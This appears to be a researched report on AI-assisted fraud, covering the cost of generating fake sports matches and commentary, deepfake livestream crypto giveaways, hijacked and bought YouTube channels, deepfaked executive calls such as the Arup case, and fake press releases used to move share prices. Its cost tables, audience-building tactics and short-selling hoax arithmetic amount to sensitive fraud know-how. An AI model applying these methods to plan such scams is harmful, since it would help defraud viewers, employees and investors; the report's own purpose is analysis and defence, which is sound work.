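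Leagues have such records, which is partly why they have adopted automatic commentary faster than clubs, according to Sports AI Radar's *Leagues and events are turning their apps into an AI second commentator* (2026). The DP World Tour, a professional golf circuit, uses it to cover shots by every player, not only the leaders, which no broadcaster could afford to do with human commentators. Someone inventing a minor fixture also needs cheap commentary on an event that few people follow. Language is becoming less of a barrier. *NDI, NVIDIA Collaborate On Real-Time AI Multilingual Content* (Kurz, 2026) describes a system for producing live programmes in several languages at once, which its makers planned to demonstrate as a proof of concept in September 2026.

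Delay in generating commentary hardly matters to a fraudster. A genuine live system has to wait for someone to report the event, then for a language model to write a sentence and a speech model to voice it. A fraudster who invents the event can prepare the commentary beforehand, and even one working live can delay the video by a few seconds.

Synthetic speech costs very little. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists live voice sessions at 5 cents a minute, so three hours cost $9, plus a separate charge for any other model working behind the voice. Google charges $10 per million audio tokens for its cheaper speech model. At about 25 tokens a second, a rate inferred from Google's other audio prices, three hours of prepared commentary would cost roughly $2.70.

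### A generated match against 21 villagers

At Molipur the promised wages came to 21 × 400 = 8,400 rupees a match, or about $105. A full-length match in the format the gang copied takes about three hours (10,800 seconds), so generated footage of that length would cost less than the players only if each usable second cost under about one cent. The gang's own matches were much shorter. Over 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), the threshold rises to about four cents.

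In August 2026, Google's list prices for video at 720p, a basic high-definition picture, ran from 5 cents a second for Veo 3.1 Lite to 40 cents for standard Veo 3.1. In November the company released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at 7 cents, 30% below its predecessor, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). TechRepublic puts the predecessor at 3 cents for 360p, a blurrier picture meant for previews. xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* lists 14 cents. In China, 钛媒体 reports that Vidu Q4 Preview normally costs 0.6 yuan a second at 720p and had a launch offer from 0.09 yuan. The table converts yuan prices at 7 yuan to the dollar and assumes that every clip is usable at the first attempt.

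| Model | Price per second | 45-minute match | Three-hour match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q4 Preview, launch offer | from $0.013 | $35 | $139 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, 360p | $0.03 | $81 | $324 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $135 | $540 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $189 | $756 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview, normal price | $0.086 | $231 | $926 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | $0.14 | $378 | $1,512 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $1,080 | $4,320 |

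At three hours, none of them beats $105. At 45 minutes, only the launch offer and the blurry preview do.

Rejected clips raise the cost of each usable second to the list price divided by the share of clips good enough to keep. 钛媒体 cites a securities firm's estimate that about 20% of clips across the industry used to succeed at the first attempt, and that up to about 90% did with Seedance 2.0. The 7 cents a second for Omni 1.2 Flash becomes about 8 cents at a 90% success rate and 35 cents at 20%. The 90% is a best case for general use, and clips for a match are harder to get right because they must all fit together. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to video models, estimates that keeping one character consistent across two shots often takes three to five attempts per shot. With four attempts per clip, a 45-minute match at 7 cents a second costs $756, about seven times the wages.

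Someone also has to watch the clips and choose which to use. A 45-minute match needs 180 clips of 15 seconds. If 90% of generated clips are usable, that means generating 200 and watching for 50 minutes. If only 20% are usable, it means generating 900 and watching for nearly four hours. Chinese studios created a full-time job doing this. A fraudster could skip the checking, but would then broadcast any faulty clips too.

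Besides wages, the gang at Molipur had about $4,000 of equipment. If a generated match costs $210 (45 minutes at 7 cents a second, with a 90% success rate), staging a match is $105 cheaper, and the equipment pays for itself after about 38 matches, or 13 days at three a day. If every clip takes four attempts, the equipment pays for itself in about two days. Generation could therefore save money for somebody planning a very short league, if bettors would watch the result.

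These are all prices for a company's service, and running a model yourself can be far cheaper. At the speed reported for Helios, one chip would take about 3.7 hours to generate three hours of video at 24 frames a second. That would cost less than the wage bill at any rent below about $28 an hour, and such chips usually rent for a few dollars an hour. At that price, a generated second costs about a tenth of a cent, well under the threshold even with several attempts. The price of a fake match is therefore already low enough. The obstacle is that Helios makes videos of about a minute, with all the problems with bodies, shirts and replays that the better commercial models haven't solved.

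Service prices may fall to a cent anyway, as six more cuts of 30% would bring Omni Flash below that. But 钛媒体 notes that ByteDance raised the price of its newest flagship by at least 50%. According to 王, OpenAI's video model Sora closed in the first half of 2026 because of commercial difficulties, so some low prices may not last.

### Loops, old footage and single faces

Few fraudsters need three hours of new video, because they can loop a short clip. At 7 cents a second, a 30-second clip costs $2.10, or $10.50 with five attempts. Looped for three hours, the $10.50 clip costs about a tenth of a cent per second shown. Loops suit crowds, ceremonies and speeches, where viewers expect little to happen, and the AI-made World Cup opening ceremony ran as one. A match can't be looped, because the score has to change and anyone who watches for a few minutes will see the same move again.

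Reusing old footage avoids the cost of generating video, and the ball and players are real. New commentary for a 90-minute match would add $4.50 at OpenAI's rate. Viewers can spot the reuse from details that tie the recording to its original date, like the puffer jacket in the Florida summer, or by comparing it with the original broadcast.

Altering only a face or a voice keeps most of the real recording too. Editing services may still charge for every second, but the model has far less to generate convincingly, since the hall, the audience and the speaker's movements come from the camera. Fameplay used this method lawfully to create the football presenter AILA, combining a real actress's movements and gestures with a fully synthetic face (Priestley, 2026, *Move over Gary Lineker...meet AILA, the AI football presenter*). HeyGen's Avatar IV, listed on OpenRouter, needs only a photograph and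 a script to produce a talking head with matching lip movements, expressions and gestures.

A person talking to a camera is much easier to generate than a match, because there is no ball, second team or replay from another angle. Auclair judged the casino's fake Bruno Fernandes strikingly realistic, and the promotion needed nobody else in the picture. At 7 cents a second, ten minutes of such a speech costs $42, less than a twentieth of the $930 that the average giveaway stream in Liu and colleagues' sample took. A three-hour match at the same price would cost about four fifths of that $930.

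## Fake livestreams and public events aimed at ordinary viewers

Fraudsters who target the public usually fake a speech, which can be very short. On 18 June 2024, a YouTube channel calling itself "Tesla" streamed a fake Elon Musk on stage at a company event, promising to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent. The scammers looped the 200-second speech for more than seven hours.

### The Musk stream of June 2024

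The fullest account of this stream is DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024). Someone altered footage of a real Tesla event so that Musk appeared to deliver a new script. A language model may well have written the script, since the fake Musk read out what sound like section headings, such as "Closing Announcements". Generating 200 seconds of new video would cost $14 at 7 cents a second, a typical price in late 2026.

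A QR code on the screen led to a website with a ticker of invented transactions. Scanning the code also moved viewers from YouTube to their phones, away from the platform's moderators. The scammers had closed the chat to ordinary viewers, so viewers could not warn each other. The only messages came from an account named "Elon Musk", which claimed that viewers had already received more than 750 bitcoin.

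The theft in this case is well documented. DFRLab traced $50,537 in deposits to the scammers' wallets: $40,290 in bitcoin, $6,422 in Dogecoin and $3,825 in ether. It reports that the scammers collected the deposits over two hours, although the stream ran much longer. The amount stolen could be higher, because the scammers replaced some wallets, probably to hide that they never sent money back to viewers. It could also be lower if they made some of the deposits themselves to make the wallets look active.

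YouTube's counter showed as many as 81,000 simultaneous viewers. DFRLab recorded the count once a minute, 223 times in all, and found sudden swings of up to 20,000 viewers. It concluded that the operators had probably inflated the count.

The channel really belonged to Champs Network, which publishes video game trailers. It had 420,000 subscribers and YouTube's verification tick, which remained after the scammers renamed the channel. They hid its videos and added Tesla's logo and banner, but forgot the "community" tab, which still held posts about games. Soon after the stream ended, 2,131 videos reappeared. When a viewer suggested somebody had hacked the channel, the owner replied "not a prob" with a smirking emoji.

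DFRLab therefore raises the possibility that the owner had lent out the channel for a share of the money, but found no proof. Three days later, scammers used another verified channel, Leo-Kun, and gave it the same fake Tesla handle. Leo-Kun publishes stick-figure cartoons and had about 631,000 subscribers. Its owner publicly asked YouTube for help, so it was probably hijacked.

### The fake Nvidia keynote of October 2025

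On 28 October 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the keynote at a company conference. About 20 minutes in, some 90,000 people appeared to be watching a deepfake of him on a channel displaying the name "NVIDIA Live". According to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam* (2025), the channel was really called Offxbeatz, and its stream was the top YouTube result for the conference's name.

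The scammers needed a reason for a chip executive to talk about cryptocurrency, so the fake Huang announced that he was briefly postponing the main talk for a surprise, a "crypto mass adoption event". He then praised Nvidia's chips for powering several cryptocurrencies and directed viewers to a QR code.

Tom's Hardware reports that the fake NVIDIA livestream had 95,000 viewers at one point, while the real keynote had 12,000. Engadget's *More people watched a fake NVIDIA livestream than the real thing* (2025) gives 100,000 and about 20,000. If the counter was right, the fake had between five and eight times as many viewers. Engadget cautions that nobody knows whether the 100,000 accounts belonged to real people, how long they stayed or how the operators had promoted the stream. The real keynote later passed 200,000 views, but that figure includes everyone who ever opened the video, so it can't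 be compared with a count of simultaneous viewers.

The stream was plainly an attempt at fraud, but nobody has documented a theft. Engadget couldn't establish whether any viewer had fallen for the offer, and neither outlet traced the wallets behind the QR code, so the amount stolen, if any, is unknown.

### The World Cup ceremony of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, as the World Cup opened in Mexico City, a YouTube channel called Focus Lab streamed an AI-made opening ceremony to the largest of the three audiences. The operators apparently asked viewers for nothing. 字母AI's *世界杯“名场面”，居然是AI造假？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 钛媒体, reports that the operators looped a little over an hour of video for 12 hours, drawing a peak of more than 210,000 simultaneous viewers and 1.42 million total views. The OECD entry on the case gives a similar total, but the Chinese article is the only source for the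 peak.

The fake ceremony video showed elephants on the pitch and Argentine flags in a stadium that was supposed to be in one of the three host countries, the United States, Canada and Mexico. According to the OECD's summary, it misled hundreds of thousands of people, but a view count can't establish that because some viewers may have left when they saw the elephants and others may have stayed because of them. The real ceremony drew about 1.2 billion people, according to DW's *AI fakes at the World Cup* (2026), roughly a thousand times the fake's view count.

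Nobody has documented a theft here either, and neither account of the stream mentions a request for payment. Its operators may have earned money from advertisements, as the makers of the fake Club World Cup highlights did, but they haven't published any earnings. Their costs were probably modest, since an hour of video at 7 cents a second costs about $250 if every clip is usable. Looping that hour to fill the other 11 saved them about $2,800.

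### How a stream gathers its audience

All three streams used the name of a company or event that people were already looking for, and two of them ran at the same time as the real event. This trick predates generative AI. When Musk hosted the American television show *Saturday Night Live* in May 2021, scammers hijacked several YouTube accounts to run fake streams of the programme. They took more than $9 million over that weekend, according to Tenable's *Fake Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin, Cardano, Ripple and Shiba Inu Giveaways Proliferate*. Two months later, when Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, flew to space, other scammers streamed the news and falsely promised that he would give away 1,000 bitcoin.

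Scammers took in about 180 times as much over the 2021 weekend as DFRLab traced in the Musk case. Musk's appearance had excited Dogecoin's buyers, and several channels were running at once, so the two sums don't measure how appealing the videos were. But the comparison shows that scammers could steal millions from viewers without a deepfake if they timed the streams well.

A real event also supplies some supporting evidence, because a doubtful viewer who searches for the news will find that SpaceX really is launching a rocket that day. During a SpaceX test flight on 13 October 2024, a fake channel showed a deepfake of Musk and had between 200,000 and 300,000 live views. It was the top related search result for many hours, according to Trend Micro's *SpaceX Rocket Launching Scam* (2024). The channel's name contained a stray music symbol, and it lacked the official channel's verification tick.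 Bitdefender's *Stream-Jacking 2.0* describes the same approach during the second test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket.

*Account Takeover Attacks on Social Media* (Bîzgă, 2025) lists other occasions that scammers have exploited, including the American elections, Apple's product launches, a White House cryptocurrency summit and tournaments in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Bîzgă's employer, the security company Bitdefender, counted more than 9,000 malicious livestreams on YouTube in 2024. Liu and colleagues found 2,069 streams in 26 weeks, or about 4,100 a year at that rate, but they searched only for cryptocurrency giveaways.

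#### Stolen and second-hand channels

Scammers take over existing channels because new ones have no subscribers. The Record's *Scammers hijack YouTube channels* describes how thieves email a channel's owner with a sponsorship offer or a false copyright complaint. The attached file installs a program that copies session tokens, the data that keeps a browser logged in. A thief may be able to use a token to enter the account without the password. The thieves then hide or delete the old videos and rewrite the channel's description to resemble Tesla's.

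The largest hijacked channel that Bitdefender found had 28.1 million subscribers, and the most viewed had 12.4 billion lifetime views. Bîzgă calculates that a 1% conversion rate on those views would expose 124 million potential victims. This greatly overstates the danger, because the views belong to the channel's old videos and count the same person many times. The 1% rate is also about 250 times the share of views that led someone to pay in Liu and colleagues' study. Bitdefender sells a product that protects channels, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates.

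Scammers can also buy a YouTube channel. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) followed Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, from October 2024 to March 2025. They found 4,641 YouTube channels for sale, with a combined 823 million subscribers. Public sale prices averaged $731, though the researchers suspect that cheap accounts are overrepresented. Because a YouTube channel keeps the same identifier when its name changes, the team could see what became of each one.

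The researchers called a channel "repurposed" if its new name and title had no visible connection with the old ones and its description didn't mention its past. Buyers repurposed 1,024 of the channels during the study. These channels' subscriber counts rose on average afterwards, often substantially, so most followers either didn't notice or didn't mind. About 85% of all the channels on sale were still running after 200 days, and repurposing made no significant difference to their survival.

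Cryptocurrency content appeared on 11.6% of the repurposed Fameswap channels, against 1.4% of ordinary ones. Cuevas and colleagues didn't check whether the content was fraudulent, and some buyers had innocent plans, such as turning a sports page into a musician's page. To see whether channels were being repurposed beyond Fameswap, they compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million YouTube channels. Roughly one in 400 had changed identity in three months.

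AI may help scammers more in building an audience than in the performance itself. One Fameswap channel gained 1.19 million subscribers with videos of entertaining facts, made mainly with AI tools, before it became a political news channel. A video model can produce the cheap, harmless videos that attract subscribers, and the owner can then sell the channel with its audience.

#### Search results and bought viewers

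YouTube brought viewers to these streams. A DFRLab researcher found the Musk stream through a YouTube recommendation, and the fake Nvidia and SpaceX streams reached the top of search results. The outlets don't explain the rankings, but each stream had a name that matched the search and appeared to have a large audience. DFRLab thinks scammers look for channels that meet YouTube's conditions for a stream to trend.

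That gives them a reason to buy viewers. Live viewers are harder to fake than followers or likes, because a bot counts only while it stays connected. In the profit formula, bots add to the cost C and pay nothing. They are worth buying only if they lift the stream in the rankings, which brings in more real viewers, or make the offer look popular, which raises the share of real viewers who pay.

### How many viewers pay

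In *Double and Nothing* (2023), Li, Yepuri and Nikiforakis measured how much money giveaway scams take in by studying the websites that such streams and posts lead to. When a website gets a security certificate, the issuer records it in a public log. From January to June 2022, the researchers' software monitored this log for cryptocurrency words and visited the matching sites, and a person confirmed which were scams. They found 10,079 scam pages on 3,863 domains.

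The pages listed 2,266 wallet addresses. Because blockchains are public, the team could total what the wallets for four major cryptocurrencies had received. The amount was between $24.9 million and $69.9 million, depending on the exchange rate. Bitcoin's price ranged from about $19,000 to $48,000 in those six months.

Few scammers earned much of this. The median wallet received 0.89 ether and nothing in the other three currencies. One wallet received 205 bitcoin, more than a fifth of all the bitcoin in the study. Li and colleagues concluded that success depends on driving enough traffic to the page, and expected a hijacked YouTube channel to do this far better than a weak social media account.

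They also found 595 Ripple wallets and 255 Ethereum wallets that had paid the same scammer more than once. One victim sent 1,033 Ripple coins, waited two hours and sent another 1,001, perhaps believing the first payment had failed. Repeat payments raise v, the average amount each payer loses. However, some of these wallets may belong to exchanges, which send money for many customers from one address.

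*Double and Nothing* gives no viewer figures, so it can't supply N or q in the formula. Liu and colleagues could supply both because they monitored the streams live. Every half hour, their software searched YouTube for live streams matching cryptocurrency keywords. It recorded two seconds of each stream every seven and a half minutes, enough to catch a QR code, and followed the links to the wallets. The team counted a payment only if it arrived during a stream or within eight hours of its end, and excluded transfers from known scam wallets.

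This is stricter than adding up everything a wallet receives, and it explains part of the gap between the $1.9 million Liu and colleagues found from YouTube and the tens of millions in the earlier study. The earlier study also covered scams promoted anywhere. When Liu and colleagues searched Twitter for that study's 3,863 domains, they found only 361.

On Twitter, the researchers traced 528 payers to 457,248 scam tweets, about one payer per thousand tweets. The scams took in roughly $6 per tweet, compared with $930 per livestream, though a tweet takes almost no effort. The researchers also cite an older study in which 0.00001% of emails advertising medicines led to a sale. Livestream views led to payments at a rate about 400 times higher.

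The table applies their YouTube figures to streams of different sizes. In those figures, 0.0039% of views produced a payer, and each payer brought in about $4,800 after any blocking.

| Stream | Views | Expected payers | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average giveaway stream in the study | 4,900 | 0.2 | $930 |
| Fake Nvidia keynote, if 95,000 real people watched | 95,000 | 3.7 | $18,000 |
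| Fake World Cup ceremony, if it had offered a giveaway | 1,420,000 | 55 | $270,000 |

The last row is probably far too high, because people looking for a football ceremony are less likely to own cryptocurrency than people searching for bitcoin. The Nvidia estimate could be too low, because more than 95,000 people may have visited the stream, or too high, because many of the 95,000 may have been bots. A single stream can also be far from the average. For example, Coinbase's customers tried to send about $5 million to the flying-car stream.

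The same rates can be used to estimate the Musk stream's audience from its takings. Takings of $50,537 correspond to about ten payers and 270,000 views. If each viewer stayed for ten minutes, which is a guess, the seven-hour stream would have averaged about 6,400 viewers, compared with the 81,000 shown on its counter. The takings are consistent with an audience made up largely of bots.

Small streams can leave little profit once costs are included. A scammer who paid $14 for the clip and $731 for a second-hand channel, then used the channel for one average stream that took in $930, would make only $185. The channel accounts for 98% of the cost, so free video would barely raise the profit. Hijacking or borrowing a channel, or using the same one for several streams, would raise it much more. This fits DFRLab's observation that the Tesla disguise moved from one established channel to another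 within days.

Belief may not be what limits q, either. In *The Kids Are All Right* (2025), 85 American teenagers and 205 adults watched scam videos offering free goods, and 9.2% thought the offers were legitimate. If the same share believed a cryptocurrency stream, only about one believer in 2,400 would have paid. The comparison is loose, since the experiment tested a different scam on people who had agreed to watch. But it suggests that many deceived viewers still don't pay, perhaps because they own no cryptocurrency or leave before the offer, which a more convincing deepfake wouldn't change.

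### Fakes that earn money without theft

Like Focus Lab, the channel Festival Universe streamed its own World Cup ceremony. The stream lasted about two hours, and over 12,000 people liked it while it was live. A clip from near the ten-minute mark spread as footage of Ghana's team entering the stadium, according to DUBAWA's *Viral video showing Ghana's 2026 World Cup ceremony entry AI-generated*. DW examined another clip, nearly five minutes long, in which the stadium roof changes from round to oval and from open to closed between shots.

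An AI-made video of Shakira singing at the 2026 World Cup opening ceremony drew 450,000 plays on X. In the video, she named countries that hadn't qualified, including Nigeria. 字母AI reports that this should have exposed the fake, but some commenters were touched that she had mentioned a team that wasn't there. Unlike a bookmaker checking a minor friendly, viewers could easily compare the clip with an official recording. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Shakira's FIFA World Cup 2026 Opening Song Performance* (2026) notes that FIFA had posted the real performance, a duet with the Nigerian singer Burna Boy, on its YouTube channel.

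People who share these clips may believe they are real, and sharing a fake carelessly isn't fraud. The original makers mostly want attention, and the World Cup offers a huge audience. YouTube (2026) counted more than 1.7 billion people watching videos related to the tournament.

Fake event footage can also attract paying customers. An Instagram account under the name Chiara Cleo posted a clip of an AI-generated woman presented as a Brazilian fan in the stands, and it reached nearly 40 million plays. The account, which had more than 340,000 followers, directed people to a subscription site for suggestive pictures, according to The Brussels Times' *Viral videos of young women in World Cup stadiums are AI-generated* (2026). Unlike the victims of the Musk stream, subscribers receive what they pay for, but those who think the woman is real are still deceived about what they are buying.

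Fakes that make no money can also harm people. One of the most widely seen images of the tournament showed a German fan who looked like Adolf Hitler. Someone had used OpenAI's tools to alter a real broadcast picture of Jan Weitzel, whose son remained recognisable beside him. Weitzel went to the police in Germany and the United States, and the FBI questioned him. Others then animated the image so that the German fans gave Nazi salutes.

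## Fake company announcements and fake business meetings

A fraud on a company can work by deceiving one person with the authority to move its money, whereas fake livestreams need thousands of viewers because hardly any of them pay. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video conference in which all the other participants were fake. Other fraudsters publish a false announcement in a company's name and trade on the change in its share price.

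### The Arup meeting

The Arup fraud began in mid-January with a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reports. He joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

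A senior police officer told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the scammers had built the deepfakes from YouTube video and audio of the real executives. They had recorded everything in advance, and nobody on the screen talked with the employee. Recording in advance let the scammers discard any clip that looked wrong, and they never had to respond to anything unexpected. It also left them vulnerable, because a question to the finance chief would have gone unanswered.

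The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the transactions with Arup's headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. All the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. Police had made no arrests a week later, and none of these sources mentions any money being recovered. Arup said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

The length of the meeting isn't public, but at 7 cents a second, ten minutes of video for each of five faces would cost $210 today.

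### Why several faces persuade more than one

A fake meeting can be more convincing than a call from one impostor because the other participants seem to confirm that the caller is genuine and that the request for a secret payment is normal. An employee who doubts the finance chief's face may be reassured by seeing a colleague's, and would have to question the order in front of several senior people.

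Treating each face on a video call as separate evidence is a mistake, because anyone who can fake the finance chief from YouTube clips can fake four colleagues the same way. Suppose an employee thinks a request has an even chance of being fraudulent, and that a scammer could pass off a fake colleague on video only one time in ten. One convincing face should cut the estimated chance of fraud from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11. Five would cut it to about 1 in 100,000 if each were an independent test. But if the first face is fake, the others probably are too, so the chance of fraud stays close to 1 in 11.

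A meeting also feels like confirmation of an earlier message. The Arup employee had doubts about a written message, and the video call seemed to settle them. But the same people had sent the message and arranged the call, so the call was no evidence that the message was real.

Nobody has published an experiment comparing a fake meeting with a single fake caller in a real finance department. Later cases suggest that two people who appear to vouch for each other may be enough without a full meeting.

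### Fake lawyers and cloned voices

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men over a series of such frauds. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The men allegedly took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Police arrested them in Spain and Britain, and U.S. extradition requests are pending. No court has yet tested the allegations.

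*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one attempt from the indictment. On 8 October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment bank received an email, apparently from the bank's chief executive, about a confidential deal. It arrived through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Prosecutors say that in such cases the group tried to get the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then passed the employee to a fake lawyer, who eventually supplied the account details for the payment.

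The lawyers' names generally belonged to real people at large firms. An employee who searched for one would find a genuine profile, but it wouldn't show whether the caller was that lawyer.

One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for impersonating the lawyers. It included a legal reason for secrecy and an answer for employees who asked whether any colleagues knew about the deal. The answer was that none had signed the agreement yet and that the chief executive had expected the question. After that, an employee would feel that even mentioning the deal to a colleague was disobedient.

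Unlike the fake participants in the Arup case in Hong Kong, these could hold a conversation, because a person did the talking and AI supplied the voice or face. An unexpected question is therefore less likely to expose them, especially if the caller has prepared for it.

*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists six victims: hospitals in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank, a Massachusetts finance company, a Florida pet food company and a British technology company. Each lost between $2.6 million and $11.5 million, and together they lost about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in at least nine countries before the group converted it to cryptocurrency, according to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026).

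These figures can be put into the profit formula for a rough estimate. The six victims lost $5.3 million each on average. If that average held, about 24 companies would account for the $129 million. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies. Even if it targeted only 2,000, about 1.2% would have paid, and the group would have taken roughly $64,500 per target, compared with about 19 cents per view for a giveaway livestream. At $64,500 per target, the group could afford a human caller for every attempt, so saving labour with AI hardly mattered. A cloned voice would have been worth using only because it made employees more likely to pay.

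The largest single loss came from a message and a phone call. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice then confirmed the instruction. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

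Fideuram lost €95 million ($108 million), more than four times what Arup lost. It quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover about €53 million. The sources report that €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

Fraudsters have also succeeded by imitating a single voice. In 2025, according to Reuters, scammers posing as an Italian minister persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which the authorities later recovered.

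| Case | Fake roles | Means | Amount taken | Amount recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues | Message, recorded video conference | $25.6 million | None reported |
| Moratti, 2025 | Government minister | Cloned voice | Nearly €1 million | All |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Parent company's chief executive, outside lawyer | WhatsApp message, call in a cloned voice | €95 million | About €53 million |
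| US indictment, 2024–2026 | Chief executives, outside lawyers | Emails, voice and video calls | About $129 million (alleged) | None reported |

### Where a second channel would have stopped the payment

Confirmation through a second channel means contacting the supposed requester using contact details the request didn't supply, such as a phone number the company already has on file. It works however good the deepfake is, because the scammers don't control who answers.

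At Arup, contact with headquarters exposed the fraud, but only after the payments had been made. If the transfers were of equal size, each was worth about HK$13 million. A call to headquarters before the first transfer would have prevented the whole loss, and a call right after it would have prevented 93% of the loss.

A confirmation call by Fideuram's finance department would not have prevented the loss, because the order really did come from the chairman, who would have told staff to go ahead. A call from the chairman to Intesa's chief executive would have been more useful. Checking only that an instruction came from the boss does not protect a company when scammers have deceived the boss.

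A second approver can help only if that person does more than trust the first. In the New York case, the employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million and the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons the indictment doesn't give. A month later, the Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to what prosecutors describe as the same method. Brinsa suggests that someone who wasn't on the call should confirm the receiving account using information the callers didn't supply. He adds that the company should back an employee who delays a payment to do this, even if the request turns out to be genuine. Without that assurance, the employee risks annoying a real chief executive every time the check finds nothing wrong.

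If all of this fails, the company has made an approved payment, and any repayment depends on reimbursement rules that differ between countries.

### False announcements that move a share price

The fake Nvidia keynote of October 2025 used the chief executive's likeness to ask viewers for cryptocurrency. Fraudsters could instead use such a video to move the company's share price. Two well-documented market frauds, in 2000 and 2016, needed only a press release written without AI.

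The first case involved Emulex, a Californian maker of networking equipment. On 17 and 18 August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at an average of $80. In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Instead, the price rose to over $113, leaving Jakob with a paper loss of more than $97,000.

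Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a press release distributor. On the evening of 24 August, he used a false name to email it a fake Emulex release, which claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that regulators were investigating the accounts, and that Emulex would restate its profit as a loss. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2000), described what followed in a complaint six days after the hoax.

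Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and 2.3 million shares changed hands over the next 16 minutes. The price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in that time, wiping $2.2 billion off the company's value, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. The price recovered that day and closed at $105.75.

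Jakob bought back his 3,000 shares just before the halt and made more than $54,000, or about $18 a share, so he must have paid around $62, well above the lowest price. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold three days later for a profit of over $186,000. More than three quarters of his $241,000 profit therefore came from the share price's recovery. As one of the few people who knew that the news was false, he could buy while others were selling in alarm.

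Authorities estimated that investors lost about $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Accused in Emulex Hoax Is Released on Bail*. That is about 200 times what Jakob made. Every share sold in a panic had a buyer, so most of the money probably went to traders who had nothing to do with the hoax.

On 22 November 2016, the Paris office of the news agency Bloomberg received a fake press release in the name of Vinci, a large French construction company. Much like the Emulex story, it claimed that the company had found serious accounting irregularities, dismissed its finance director and restated a reported profit as a loss. The release arrived at 16:05, and two journalists sent its main points to Bloomberg's subscribers between 16:06:04 and 16:07. Vinci's share price fell 18.28%, according to France's markets regulator, the AMF. Global Construction Review rounds the fall to 20%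 and reports that it took less than five minutes and removed about $5 billion of value.

Bloomberg published a denial seven minutes after its journalists relayed the false information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021), an American group that wrote in Bloomberg's support. The group adds that the authorities never identified or prosecuted the hoaxers. It is therefore unknown whether they traded on the fall or made any money. A short position worth €1 million would have gained about €183,000 at the lowest price and about €40,000 at the close, when the share was more than 4% down.

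### How the trade pays, and what gets in the way

A fraudster who has sold short needs to buy the shares back before the price recovers. For example, if a fraudster sells 10,000 shares short at $50 and a false press release pushes the price down by 20%, buying them back at $40 earns $10 a share, or $100,000. The table shows how three obstacles change this profit.

| What happens | Average sale price | Average buy-back price | Profit |
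|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | $50.00 | $40.00 | $100,000 |
| Few people trade the share | $48.00 | $43.00 | $50,000 |
| The exchange halts trading until the company denies the story | $50.00 | $49.50 | $5,000 |
| The exchange cancels the buy-back, and the price recovers to $51 | $50.00 | $51.00 | −$10,000 |

Thin trading makes a hoax less profitable because the fraudster's own orders move the price. If only a few thousand shares normally change hands in an hour, selling 10,000 before the hoax pushes the price down, and buying them back afterwards pushes it up. Shares in large companies trade heavily enough to avoid this problem, but more journalists and professional investors follow those companies, so a denial is likely to come sooner. Emulex suited a hoaxer unusually well because so many people were trading it. Jakob's buy-back was only about 0.13% of the shares traded in those 16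 minutes.

A trading halt leaves the fraudster holding the position while the company issues its denial. The fraudster does worse if the exchange cancels purchases made at a price distorted by false news, because the fraudster then still owes the borrowed shares and has to buy them again at the corrected price. Jakob's trades evidently stood, since the SEC counted the gains from them as his profit.

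Account records are most useful after a hoax. Brokers know who their customers are, and anyone who sold short a few days before the hoax and bought back during it will stand out, however small the trade. The SEC listed Jakob's trades within six days of the hoax. Records are less useful against a hoaxer who trades through someone else's account, and no use against one who doesn't trade.

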